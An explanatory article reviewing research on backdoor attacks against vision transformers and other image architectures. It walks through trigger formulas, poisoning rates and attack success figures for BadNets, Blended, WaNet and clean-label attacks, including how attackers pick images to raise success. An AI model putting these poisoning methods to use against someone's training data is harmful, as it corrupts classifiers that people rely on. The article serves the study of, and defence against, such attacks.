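# Backdoor attacks on vision transformers and other newer image-recognition architectures

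## What is a backdoor attack, and how do newer vision models read an image?

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. A backdoored image classifier sorts ordinary pictures as well as any other, but it gives an answer the attacker chose in advance when a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Researchers first described such attacks in 2017, when most image recognition used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply small learned filters across an image. Other designs have since become common. Vision transformers (ViTs) cut an image into squares and relate the squares to one another, all-MLP networks do something similar with simpler parts, and state-space models scan the squares in order. Each combines information from distant parts of a picture differently, and a trigger is part of that information, so a change of architecture could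 plausibly make a backdoor harder or easier to plant.

### A white square in the corner

In a hypothetical backdoor attack, the training set contains 50,000 colour photographs, each 224 by 224 pixels, in ten classes of 5,000. An attacker picks 500 photographs that do not show trucks, pastes a white square of 16 by 16 pixels into the bottom-right corner of each, and changes their labels to "truck". The owner of the data doesn't notice and trains a classifier on the whole set. To fit both the clean and the altered examples, the classifier must learn to label a photograph of a cat "cat" unless it has the white square in the corner, in which case the label is "truck". Anyone who knows about the square can then add it to nearly any photograph to make the classifier label it "truck".

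Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, write this kind of alteration as

x′ = (1 − m)x + mt

where x is the original image and x′ the poisoned one. The trigger t is an image of the same size that contains the white square. The mask m is a grid of numbers, 1 where the square goes and 0 everywhere else, and the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a grey pixel of 120 under the square becomes 0 × 120 + 1 × 255 = 255. A grey pixel anywhere else keeps its 120.

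Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers lie from the labels. On the poisoned set the loss has two parts:

L = (1 − ε) × [average of ℓ(f(x), y) over clean images] + ε × [average of ℓ(f(x′), y_target) over triggered images]

Here f is the model, ℓ the loss on a single image, y the correct label, y_target the attacker's label and ε the share of altered images. The first part trains the model to classify clean pictures correctly, and the second trains it to answer "truck" whenever the square is present. In the example their weights are 0.99 and 0.01. An attacker who runs the training can set this balance directly, and the loss that Doan and colleagues describe includes a constant that does so. If the attacker only supplies data, they control the balance through the number of altered images.

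Altering one in a hundred training pictures can be enough. The 500 altered pictures show cats, ships, birds and so on, and the only thing they share is the square, so learning the square is by far the easiest way to fit them. The usual training method also helps the attacker. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that each update depends most on the examples the model currently gets wrong, and that early in training it gets almost all the mislabelled ones wrong.

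*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced the attack, compares a backdoored network to two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and another that detects the trigger and overrides the first. The attacker cannot add a second network because the user chooses the architecture, so the weights of a single network have to do both jobs, which they evidently can. In a backdoored classifier of handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger. In a traffic-sign detector they found no such filters, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

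### Measuring the attack

Three numbers describe most experiments. The first is the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, here 500 / 50,000 = 1%. Papers calculate it in slightly different ways. Gu and colleagues keep the original pictures and add altered copies, which would make the rate 500 / 50,500, or 0.99%. The difference grows as more copies are added. For example, 5,000 added copies are 10% of the original set but 9.1% of the enlarged one.

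Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on images without a trigger. Suppose the owner tests a backdoored model on 10,000 such photographs, 1,000 per class, and it classifies 9,400 correctly, or 94%. The same network trained on untampered data might have reached 94.2%. The owner has no such network to compare with, and a loss of 0.2 points would hardly raise suspicion anyway. Testing on clean images therefore reveals almost nothing about whether the model has a backdoor.

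The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues exclude images that already belong to that class, because calling a real truck a truck doesn't show that the attack worked. That leaves 9,000 of the 10,000 test photographs. If the model calls 8,730 of them trucks once they carry the square, the ASR is 97%. Including the real trucks would raise it only to 97.3% (9,730 / 10,000). The difference is larger when the attack fails. A model that ignored the square and made no mistakes would score 0% without the real trucks and 10% with them, or 50% with them if there were only two classes.

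Other conventions vary too. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) accepts a prediction only if the model gives it a probability above 0.85. It also measures how often a wrong trigger activates the backdoor, which ideally never happens. Small differences in ASR between papers may come from such choices, so they deserve little weight.

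### Local and distributed triggers

The white square is a local trigger, meaning it is confined to a small region, and the attack in the example is essentially BadNets. Gu and colleagues first tried it on digits, with a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the corner, and then on American traffic signs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored detector misclassified 90.3% of the stop signs bearing the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Many papers call such a trigger a "patch", which can be confusing because the pieces into which a vision transformer cuts an image are also called patches.

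A distributed trigger covers the whole image. In the attack known as Blended, Chen and colleagues mix a second picture faintly into the first:

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

where k is the second picture and α the strength of the mixture. This is the earlier formula with the mask set to α at every pixel. With α at 0.2, a grey pixel of 120 that meets a white pixel of k becomes 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 255 = 147. (The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) covers both attacks with one expression, in which a mask fixes the position and a separate ratio the strength.) Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random noise as the second picture. The attacker can keep the pattern faint in the training data, where somebody might look, and make it stronger at test time, since the ASR rises with α. On a face-recognition system with about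 600,000 training images, 115 poisoned examples were enough for an ASR above 80%.

WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the image slightly, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched, and the fixed pattern of bending is the trigger. The mask formula does not describe this attack, because it moves existing pixels instead of pasting in new ones. The change in brightness at any spot depends on what the image shows there, so *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) groups WaNet with the "dynamic" triggers, which vary from input to input. People are bad at noticing small smooth distortions. When Nguyen and Tran asked human inspectors to tell altered images from clean ones, the inspectors misjudged 28.0% of the images in the WaNet test and at most 7.7% in the tests of four older attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes,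 WaNet reached an ASR of 99.55% with a clean accuracy of 94.15%.

Networks trained on warped images in the simplest way tended to learn pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warp itself, which made the backdoor easier to detect. Nguyen and Tran therefore added correctly labeled images with other, random distortions, so that only the chosen warp led to the target class. They assumed an attacker with full control of training, while Doan and colleagues run WaNet with an attacker who can only contribute data, so two results under the name WaNet may not describe the same attack.

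### Wrong labels and right ones

The running example is a dirty-label attack, meaning that the poisoned images have false labels. Its weakness is that anyone who checks can see that a picture of a cat marked "truck" is mislabeled. Turner and colleagues found about 20 of the 100 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000 by looking through only about 300 examples. To choose which examples to check, they trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trustworthy images and used it to find those that fitted their labels worst.

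A clean-label attack leaves the labels correct. Pasting the square only onto pictures of real trucks mostly fails, because the model can classify them from the wheels and cab and so learns little from the square. When Turner and colleagues tried this with the BadNets trigger, the ASR exceeded 50% for only one class, even at 25% poisoning. They then made the poisoned pictures harder to recognise, while ensuring that a human would still accept the label. They either distorted the pictures slightly to confuse a separate classifier or used an image generator to blend them partway towards another class. This made the wheels and cab less informative and the square more useful for classification. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes in its review of this literature that clean-label methods still generally need a higher poisoning rate and reach a lower ASR. An experiment with dirty labels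 therefore shows how vulnerable a model is to the easier attack, and a low ASR under clean labels may be due more to a weak attack than to a strong architecture.

### Three ways in

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, distinguishes three ways to plant a backdoor: poisoning the training data, changing a model's weights directly, and using malicious code. Direct weight changes include tampering with a pretrained model that a victim then downloads and adapts to a new task. Malicious code includes changes to the program that defines the network, and *BadScan* (2024) describes one such change that stays effective after the model is retrained from scratch.

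The threat model describes what the attacker knows and controls, and it matters as much as the trigger. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can slip in only a few examples. Gu and colleagues assumed a dishonest contractor who trains the model and may change anything except the architecture, as long as the model passes the customer's accuracy test. Doan and colleagues, who work on transformers, let the attacker only add data. The data-only assumptions suit a comparison of architectures best, because the attacker cannot adjust the training to make a backdoor work in a network that would otherwise resist it.

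### How each architecture moves information across an image

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of learned weights, often three by three, over the image, and each output depends only on the pixels under the grid. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that detects a white corner can detect it anywhere in the image. The network combines information from distant parts of the image gradually, over several layers. With three-by-three filters moving one pixel at a time, each output of the second layer depends on a region five pixels wide, which grows to seven pixels at the third layer and 21 at the tenth. Real networks widen this region faster by shrinking the image along the way, but information about the square in the corner still has to pass through a series of local steps before the network can combine it with information about the cat in the middle.

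The vision transformer drops most of this built-in locality. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches and treat them as a language model treats words. An image of height H and width W, cut into patches of side P, gives N = HW / P² patches. A 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches therefore gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called a token. The model adds a learned position embedding to each token because the token doesn't otherwise include the patch's location in the image. It also puts an extra token, the class token, at the start of the sequence. The class token represents no part of the image but gathers information from the other tokens, and the final layer uses it alone to classify the image.

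The gathering happens through self-attention. From every token the layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v, each a linear function of the token. (This k has nothing to do with the picture k in Blended.) It compares every query with every key and turns the scores into weights:

A = softmax(qkᵀ / √d), output = Av

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax function makes the entries in each row of A positive, with a sum of 1. Row i of A gives how much of each token's value goes into the new version of token i. A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. A small network then processes each token separately, so in a standard ViT, information moves between tokens only through attention.

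If the white square used as a trigger lines up with the last patch, it changes only one of the 196 patch tokens. If the class token spread its attention evenly over all 197 tokens, including itself, the square's token would get about 0.5% of it. But the attention weights depend on the tokens' content. If training raises the score of the square's token to 4 while all others stay at 0, its share becomes e⁴ / (e⁴ + 196), or about 22%. At a score of 8, it is about 94%. A single layer can do this wherever the square is in the image. A square that straddles the borders between patches would change up to four tokens, and a Blended picture changes nearly all of them.

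Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers of trained transformers do use this reach and attend to most of the image, while others attend mainly to nearby patches, much as early convolutions do. This flexibility means that ViTs need more training data than CNNs to perform well. When trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet without strong regularisation, ViTs scored a few percentage points below CNNs of similar size. They matched or beat the CNNs only after pretraining on 14 to 300 million images. In practice, someone with 50,000 photographs would start from a pretrained ViT and adapt it. If that ViT is then compared with a CNN trained from scratch, any difference between them may come from their training histories as well as their architectures.

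*ResMLP* (Touvron, Bojanowski and Caron, 2021) keeps the image patches but replaces the attention matrix A with a learned matrix that mixes the patches in the same proportions for every image. For 196 patches, this matrix has 196 × 196 = 38,416 entries per layer. Between these mixing steps, a two-layer network processes each patch separately, as in a transformer. Instead of using a class token, the model averages the final vectors of all patches before it classifies the image. Because the mixing proportions are fixed, the square cannot attract a larger share of the mixing. It can only influence the result through what the mixed vectors contain and how the per-patch networks respond to them. Removing the mixing lowers accuracy on ImageNet by about 20 points. In the early layers the learned matrices look much like convolutions, so a ResMLP is in some respects closer to a CNN than its transformer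 origins suggest.

State-space models read the patches as a sequence and carry a compressed memory along. The core of the model that Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Mamba*, built is a recurrence:

h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t, y_t = C h_t

At step t, the memory h_t combines what remains of the old memory with the new token x_t, and y_t is the layer's output. (Here A governs the memory and is not an attention matrix.) Unrolling the recurrence shows how a trigger fades. If A were simply the number 0.9, a token seen 20 steps earlier would count for 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its original strength, and one seen 195 steps earlier would count for almost nothing. The actual model computes its step size from the input, which also changes the effective A and B, so it can keep one token and discard another. It also scans in both directions and adds the results, so the square in the bottom-right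 corner is the last patch of the forward scan and the first of the backward one. *VMamba* (2024) describes a related model that scans along four routes.

The scan is attractive because its computation grows more slowly with image size. Doubling an image's height and width produces four times as many patches. Comparing every patch with every other then takes sixteen times as much computation, while the scan takes only four times as much.

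### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Backdoor attacks resemble adversarial examples, which have a much larger literature. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and searches for an alteration that exploits a weakness it already has. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first picks the trigger and then gets the model to respond to it. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "bugs in non-malicious models". They expected backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs were fixed, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of images and treat images with those properties differently.

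The distinction matters because early comparisons of vision architectures tested adversarial examples, and some of the results were encouraging. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021), Benz, Ham and colleagues attacked a ViT, a CNN called ResNet-50, and MLP-Mixer, an all-MLP design similar to ResMLP. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.3 out of 255, it fooled the ViT on 63.6% of images, MLP-Mixer on 63.4% and the ResNet on 86.3%. At a limit of 3, the rates were 99.9%, 100% and 100%, so the advantage disappears against a stronger attacker. Benz and colleagues also say they could not rule out causes other than the architecture. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports that individual ViTs were just as vulnerable as CNNs to attackers with full knowledge of the model.

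Even a solid advantage in adversarial robustness would not carry over to backdoors. Tests of adversarial robustness measure whether a model's answer stays the same under tiny changes to the image. The white square is a larger change, since it can shift a pixel's value by a hundred levels or more, though it covers only half a percent of the pixels. The tests also use a model trained on clean data, whereas poisoning produces a different set of weights. Finally, the poisoned labels train the model to change its answer when the square appears, and a network that learns its training data well will learn that too.

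Adversarial training teaches a model to resist adversarially altered images by training it on them. Its effect on backdoors has varied across experiments. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarizes several studies as showing that models hardened against certain adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), adversarial training made three CNNs much more robust to adversarial examples but did not lower the ASR of the backdoor under study. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines "natural" backdoors, patterns that send most images to one class although nobody planted them. Mildly hardened ResNet-50 models still had some natural backdoors with an ASR above 70%. Stronger hardening helped but reduced accuracy.

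By contrast, *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports that adversarial training on handwritten digits cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5% or less. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) may explain part of the disagreement. Its experiments show that the protection depends on the kind of alteration used in training, and that several kinds easily defeat WaNet. Adversarial training can thus help against a backdoor, but its effect on one trigger poorly predicts its effect on another. Little of this evidence concerns transformers because, as Karayalçin and colleagues observe, work connecting the two kinds of attack has been limited to convolutional models.

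## Do ordinary poisoning attacks work on vision transformers?

Researchers began planting backdoors in vision transformers in late 2021, about a year after Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the architecture. That November, Peizhuo Lv and colleagues published DBIA, an attack that optimises its trigger to attract a transformer's attention. Doan and colleagues submitted a paper on ordinary triggers to a conference the same month, but it did not become public until June 2022. Also in June 2022, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) published *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, which reported what they believed to be the first evidence that vision transformers are vulnerable to backdoor attacks.

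Subramanya and colleagues froze the backbone of a pretrained ViT-Base and trained only the last layer, on ImageNet with 600 poisoned images. In each run they picked one source class and one target class, such as mountain bikes and iPods, and measured the ASR only on triggered images of the source class. Over ten such pairs, BadNets averaged an ASR of 69.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 79.09% to 78.79%. Because the backbone never trained on the poisoned data, its features must already have distinguished pictures with the square from pictures without it, and the last layer only had to learn to use that difference.

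The 600 poisoned images were about 0.05% of the training set, but ImageNet has only about 1,300 images per class, so the target class gained almost one poisoned image for every two real ones. A poisoning rate calculated over the whole dataset can understate how heavily an attack on a single pair of classes poisons the target class.

### Standard triggers on five networks

Doan and colleagues tested more triggers and more networks. They compared two transformers, the original ViT and DeiT, a version that needs less training data, with three CNNs: VGG11, ResNet18 and BiT, a larger network built for pretraining. All five started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a bigger version of ImageNet, so they did not differ in pretraining data, as compared networks often do. They then fine-tuned each network on CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and TinyImageNet (small photographs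 in 200 classes). In each training set, they had added a trigger to fewer than 10% of the images and changed those images' labels to the target class.

The table gives the ASR in percent, with clean accuracy in parentheses.

| Trigger and dataset | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 98.47 (98.93) | 97.82 (98.82) | 96.95 (93.44) | 97.17 (96.77) | 97.09 (98.51) |
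| BadNets, GTSRB | 96.46 (98.68) | 95.62 (98.55) | 91.21 (98.05) | 94.33 (98.86) | 94.77 (98.71) |
| BadNets, TinyImageNet | 98.02 (86.46) | 95.77 (87.76) | 88.57 (61.94) | 96.16 (68.67) | 96.94 (80.99) |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.98 (97.88) | 99.99 (97.92) | 99.71 (95.06) | 99.92 (96.31) | 99.99 (97.85) |
| WaNet, GTSRB | 99.74 (99.08) | 98.27 (97.55) | 99.48 (98.75) | 99.74 (99.28) | 99.98 (99.23) |
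| WaNet, TinyImageNet | 99.99 (77.48) | 98.53 (83.90) | 99.21 (64.96) | 99.98 (68.23) | 99.99 (75.90) |

Both attacks work on both transformers. Doan and colleagues saw similar results with two other triggers, a single altered pixel and ReFool, which blends in what looks like a reflection on glass. They conclude that ViTs are at least as vulnerable as CNNs, and perhaps slightly more so to BadNets. The evidence for greater vulnerability to BadNets is weak. ViT has the highest BadNets ASR on all three datasets, but it leads the best CNN by less than two points each time, and DeiT falls behind both ResNet18 and BiT on TinyImageNet.

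A WaNet backdoor with an ASR near 100% might still be noticed because of the model's accuracy on clean images. Doan and colleagues describe the clean accuracies of backdoored transformers as similar to those of clean models, but on TinyImageNet, ViT scored 86.46% with the BadNets backdoor and 77.48% with WaNet. An owner with a rough idea of the expected accuracy might notice a gap of nine points. Karayalçin and colleagues found a similar gap in a separate set of ViTs. With 10% of TinyImageNet poisoned, the WaNet model had a clean accuracy of 62.7%, against 76.2% for a model with SSBA, an attack that hides a different faint pattern in each image. The warping may not be the cause in that set, since the WaNet attacker there also controls the training procedure.

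### The ceiling effect

The experiments of Doan and colleagues show that self-attention does not prevent a backdoor. An attacker who can alter nearly a tenth of the training data can expect the model to assign almost any triggered image to the target class. The table shows little about whether one architecture resists the attack more than another, because nearly every ASR is already close to the maximum of 100%.

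A made-up example shows how much this can hide. Suppose the ASR depends on the number n of poisoned images as

ASR = n² / (n² + h²)

where h is the number needed for an ASR of 50%. Network A has an h of 50 and network B an h of 250, so B takes five times as much poison. In a training set of 50,000 images, a poisoning rate of 10% means 5,000 poisoned images, and the two networks reach 99.99% and 99.75%. Anyone would call that a tie. At 1% the figures are 99% and 80%, and at 0.1% they are 50% and 4%. The difference between the networks is the same throughout, but only the lower rates reveal it.

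In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed backdoored transformers to test a defence, so they fine-tuned three pretrained ViTs on ImageNet with BadNets triggers. The models have 12 layers each but differ in width, with 192 entries in each token's vector for ViT-T, 384 for ViT-S and 768 for ViT-B. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack success rate (ASR) was 97.02% on ViT-B but only 0.19% on ViT-T and 0.15% on ViT-S, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. When the researchers raised the poisoning rate to 10%, the ASR was 97.89% on ViT-T, 98.12% on ViT-S and 97.27% on ViT-B.

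At 1%, ViT-B was the only one of the three models with a working backdoor, although at 10% it was the most resistant, by less than a point. The wider model may pick up a rare pattern sooner during fine-tuning, but the experiment does not test that explanation, and the models' pretraining could matter too. Two models of the same design, trained on the same poisoned images, differed by 97 points at 1%, so "vision transformer" is too broad a category for a single answer.

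Low figures can be as uninformative as high ones. The 0.19% and 0.15% results show that a 1% poisoning rate was too low for ViT-T and ViT-S in this setup, but not whether 2% would have been enough or whether the attack was close to working on either model. A useful comparison needs several poisoning rates, including some at which the attack partly works.

The number of poisoned images doesn't reliably predict whether an attack will work across experiments either. Poisoning 1% of ImageNet, about 12,800 images, failed to backdoor the two smaller models, whereas Subramanya and colleagues needed only 600 poisoned images for a frozen ViT-Base. Their attack was easier because it only had to make the model mistake one class for one other class, and their model was also the size that proved vulnerable at 1%.

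### Lower poisoning rates

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the largest public collection of such measurements. It runs 12 attacks against 16 defences on four datasets, at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. The four architectures tested are two older CNNs, a newer CNN called ConvNeXt, and ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with patches of 16 by 16 pixels). Running everything through the same code removes many of the small differences that make separate papers hard to compare. Other researchers can also download the backdoored models and study them without repeating the training.

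Their own comparison of architectures uses a poisoning rate of 1% but includes only the three CNNs. It still shows differences that a higher rate could have hidden. For example, BadNets did especially well on VGG-19, while attacks whose trigger varies from image to image, such as WaNet, generally did worse on VGG-19 than on the other two CNNs.

The ViT results come from Karayalçin and colleagues, who downloaded the benchmark's ViT-B/16 models in order to study how they represent triggers. They used only the models with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, because attacks at lower rates had generally failed. At 1%, some of the models they tested reached an ASR of only about 40 to 70%. BadNets on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, shows the rise most clearly:

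| Poisoning rate | ASR of BadNets on ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 78.7% |
| 10% | 85.8% |

This is far from the near-certain success that Doan and colleagues report for BadNets, even at a poisoning rate that matches or exceeds theirs. At 5%, the model still gave 18.7% of the triggered images their correct label, so in most of the failures the trigger evidently had no effect. The trigger's small size may be one reason. Wu and colleagues noticed that a CNN was unusually slow to fit BadNets images during training, and they suspect that random cropping, a standard way to vary the training pictures, sometimes cuts off the trigger. The picture then has a false label but no trigger for the model to link to it. The same could happen with a transformer, but the gap between the two groups' results could also come from their different datasets and training procedures.

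Not every attack shows this weakness. On the same dataset, at a 5% poisoning rate, Blended reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.5% and SSBA 98.0%, while WaNet reached 75.8%. On TinyImageNet, SSBA's ASR was 89.1% at a 1% poisoning rate, 98.9% at 5% and 99.3% at 10%. On CIFAR-10, Karayalçin and colleagues tested six attacks at three poisoning rates each, and six of the 18 resulting models had an ASR below 90%.

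The low-frequency attack, which adds a faint, smooth pattern to the whole picture, failed altogether. Its ASR was always below 5% on the benchmark's available ViTs, so Karayalçin and colleagues left it out of their study. We cannot tell from these figures alone whether the attack failed because of self-attention, the training schedule or the strength of the pattern, so transformers are not necessarily immune to it.

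Training time matters for other triggers. Karayalçin and colleagues fine-tuned two more transformers themselves, DeiT-S and Swin-S (a design that restricts attention to small windows), after poisoning 10% of TinyImageNet. Five passes through the training data gave a sufficiently high ASR with BadNets, while for WaNet they used 20. Each ASR therefore applies to a particular combination of trigger, poisoning rate, model size and training procedure, and a low one may mean only that training stopped early.

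Results at lower rates also matter because 10% of ImageNet is about 128,000 pictures, more than most outsiders could slip into somebody else's dataset. Even an attacker who could add that many might prefer a lower rate. Wu and colleagues found on a CNN that a higher poisoning rate can make a backdoor easier to remove, because the poisoned images stand out more. One defence they tested, Anti-Backdoor Learning, sets aside the training images that the model learns suspiciously fast. Against a clean-label attack, none of the 500 images it set aside were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5%, but all 500 were when the rate was 10%.

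### When the labels are correct

Almost all these attacks change the labels of the poisoned images. Clean-label attacks, which leave the labels correct, are harder, and the simple versions do poorly on transformers. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who supplies images of only one class and knows nothing about the other classes or the victim's model. Someone who submits photographs of their own face to help train a recognition system would be in this position.

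The researchers poisoned 500 images in each test. That is a tenth of the target class and 1% of the training set in CIFAR-10, and a third of the target class in their version of GTSRB. They used the BadNets, Blended and SIG triggers. SIG lays faint wave-like stripes over the picture. When they chose the images at random, the ASR never exceeded 36%.

| Network and dataset | Choice of images | BadNets | Blended | SIG |
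|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | Random | 11.26% | 23.10% | 35.55% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | Selected | 47.20% | 38.63% | 45.00% |
| DeiT, GTSRB | Random | 6.66% | 26.90% | 31.86% |
| DeiT, GTSRB | Selected | 7.49% | 54.66% | 38.31% |

The lowest figures may mean the attacks failed completely. If Nguyen and colleagues included test images from the target class in their count, the 11.26% on CIFAR-10 is barely above the 10% expected from a model unaffected by the trigger.

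The rows marked "selected" give results for attackers who chose their images carefully. Turner and colleagues made images harder to classify so that the model would rely on the trigger, whereas this attacker looks for images that are already odd. Nguyen and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet50, which is a CNN, to find images whose vectors lay far from those of other images in the class. The images they found this way also helped in attacks on transformers, so the attacker doesn't need to know which architecture the victim will use.

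Selection raised the ASR in all six comparisons, but the gains varied widely. BadNets on ViT gained 36 points, Blended on DeiT gained 28, and BadNets on DeiT gained less than one. The BadNets trigger works badly on this dataset whatever the network, so the last result is not evidence that DeiT resists the attack. When Nguyen and colleagues trained CNNs on the same traffic signs with a tenth of the target class poisoned at random, BadNets reached only 5.80% on ResNet18 and 6.38% on VGG19, and selection raised these figures only to about 11% and 10%.

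On CIFAR-10 the ViT resisted the attacks better than ResNet18, but this may be because it had learned the task better, not because of self-attention. With the same number of randomly chosen images, ResNet18 had an ASR of 45.01% for BadNets, 37.55% for Blended and 60.54% for SIG, all well above the ViT's. None of these rates is close to 100%, so the gaps are real differences between the trained models. However, the ViT also had a higher clean accuracy, about 98.8% against 94.6%, and a model that recognises the target class more reliably relies less on a trigger. VGG19, which has no self-attention, was about as resistant to Blended as the ViT, with an ASR of 23.84%.

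Subramanya and colleagues had greater success with a more elaborate clean-label attack, the Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack, on their frozen ViT-Base. Its poisoned images do not contain the trigger. Each is a target-class picture with changes too slight to notice, which make the network represent it almost as it would a source-class picture with the trigger. The last layer learns to link that representation with the target class, and the real trigger produces the same representation at test time. The ASR was 61.4%, close to the 69.6% of BadNets with false labels. A frozen backbone suits this attack well because the poisoned images depend on how a particular network represents them, which full fine-tuning could change.

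## Are transformers easier to backdoor than convolutional networks?

Doan and colleagues measured nearly equal success rates for transformers and CNNs, but almost all the rates were close to 100%, so they cannot show which type is easier to backdoor. Two other studies found clear differences, but not the same ones. In the first, which attacked networks with frozen backbones, a standard ViT was more vulnerable than every CNN to all three attacks. In the second, which updated all the weights, transformers were usually slightly more vulnerable to white squares and far less vulnerable to a very faint blended picture. The two experiments differed in much more than the architectures they tested, and newer comparisons have ranked the networks in several other orders.

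### A frozen backbone and 600 poisoned images

Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, extended the group's early test of ViT-Base to more networks. They again froze the backbone and used 600 poisoned images per pair of classes, but they also tested WaNet alongside BadNets and the Hidden Trigger attack. The table gives the results in percent for the CNNs and the networks with attention.

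| Network | Clean accuracy | BadNets ASR | Hidden Trigger ASR | WaNet ASR | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.6 | 63.0 | 55.0 | 12.8 | 43.6 |
| ResNet18 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 41.8 | 26.0 | 41.3 |
| ResNet50 | 73.9 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 39.8 |
| PatchConv | 82.1 | 46.2 | 38.4 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| ViT-Base | 79.1 | 69.6 | 61.4 | 41.8 | 57.6 |
| CaiT | 82.3 | 68.7 | 81.6 | 29.3 | 59.9 |

CaiT, a transformer with extra attention layers that update only the class token, has a slightly higher average than ViT. The body of the paper says CaiT is slightly less robust, although the abstract calls ViT the least robust architecture. CaiT's average is higher only because of the Hidden Trigger attack. Under WaNet, CaiT was less vulnerable than ResNet50, and its average over BadNets and WaNet alone is almost seven points below ViT-Base's.

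PatchConv's results weaken the case that attention itself makes transformers easier to backdoor. PatchConv is mostly a convolutional network, with an attention block in place of the usual averaging at the end, and its average ASR is nearly the same as ResNet50's. Its clean accuracy is also as high as CaiT's, so a network can be accurate on ImageNet without being as easy to backdoor as the two transformers.

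Size explains part of the gap. ViT-Base has about 86 million parameters and ResNet50 about 25 million. Subramanya and colleagues also trained ViT-Small, which is close to ResNet50 in size. Its ASR was 69.0% for BadNets, 56.2% for the Hidden Trigger attack and 27.4% for WaNet. It was still much more vulnerable than ResNet50 to the two attacks with a local trigger, but slightly less vulnerable to WaNet.

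Subramanya and colleagues suggest that self-attention carries low-level features such as colours and edges deep into the network, which would make the model sensitive to a small pasted square. The table is consistent with that idea but doesn't test it.

### What a frozen backbone measures

The last layer of a classifier takes the vector z that the backbone computes for an image and gives each class c a score of w_c · z + b_c. With a frozen backbone, training can change only the weights w_c and the constants b_c. Suppose that adding the trigger to a picture of the source class s changes its vector from z to z + d. On the clean picture, the source class leads the target class t by a margin of

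m = (w_s − w_t) · z + (b_s − b_t)

and the target class overtakes it on the triggered picture only if

(w_t − w_s) · d > m

Pretraining has already fixed d for each picture. Suppose m is 6 and the trigger moves the vector by 2 units in a direction along which clean pictures hardly vary. The attack then works if the weights of the two classes differ by more than 3 in that direction. If the trigger moves the vector by only 0.2 units, the weights must differ by more than 30, which is hard to achieve with 600 examples among more than a million. If d points in a different direction for every picture, no single set of weights works well.

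The frozen-backbone experiment therefore measures how strongly and consistently a trigger shows up in the features of a clean network. By that measure, a pasted square shows up more clearly in ViT-Base than in ResNet50. This matters to anyone who downloads a pretrained network and trains only its last layer, which is common and takes little compute. The experiment does not show which network would learn the trigger more easily if training on the poisoned data updated all the weights.

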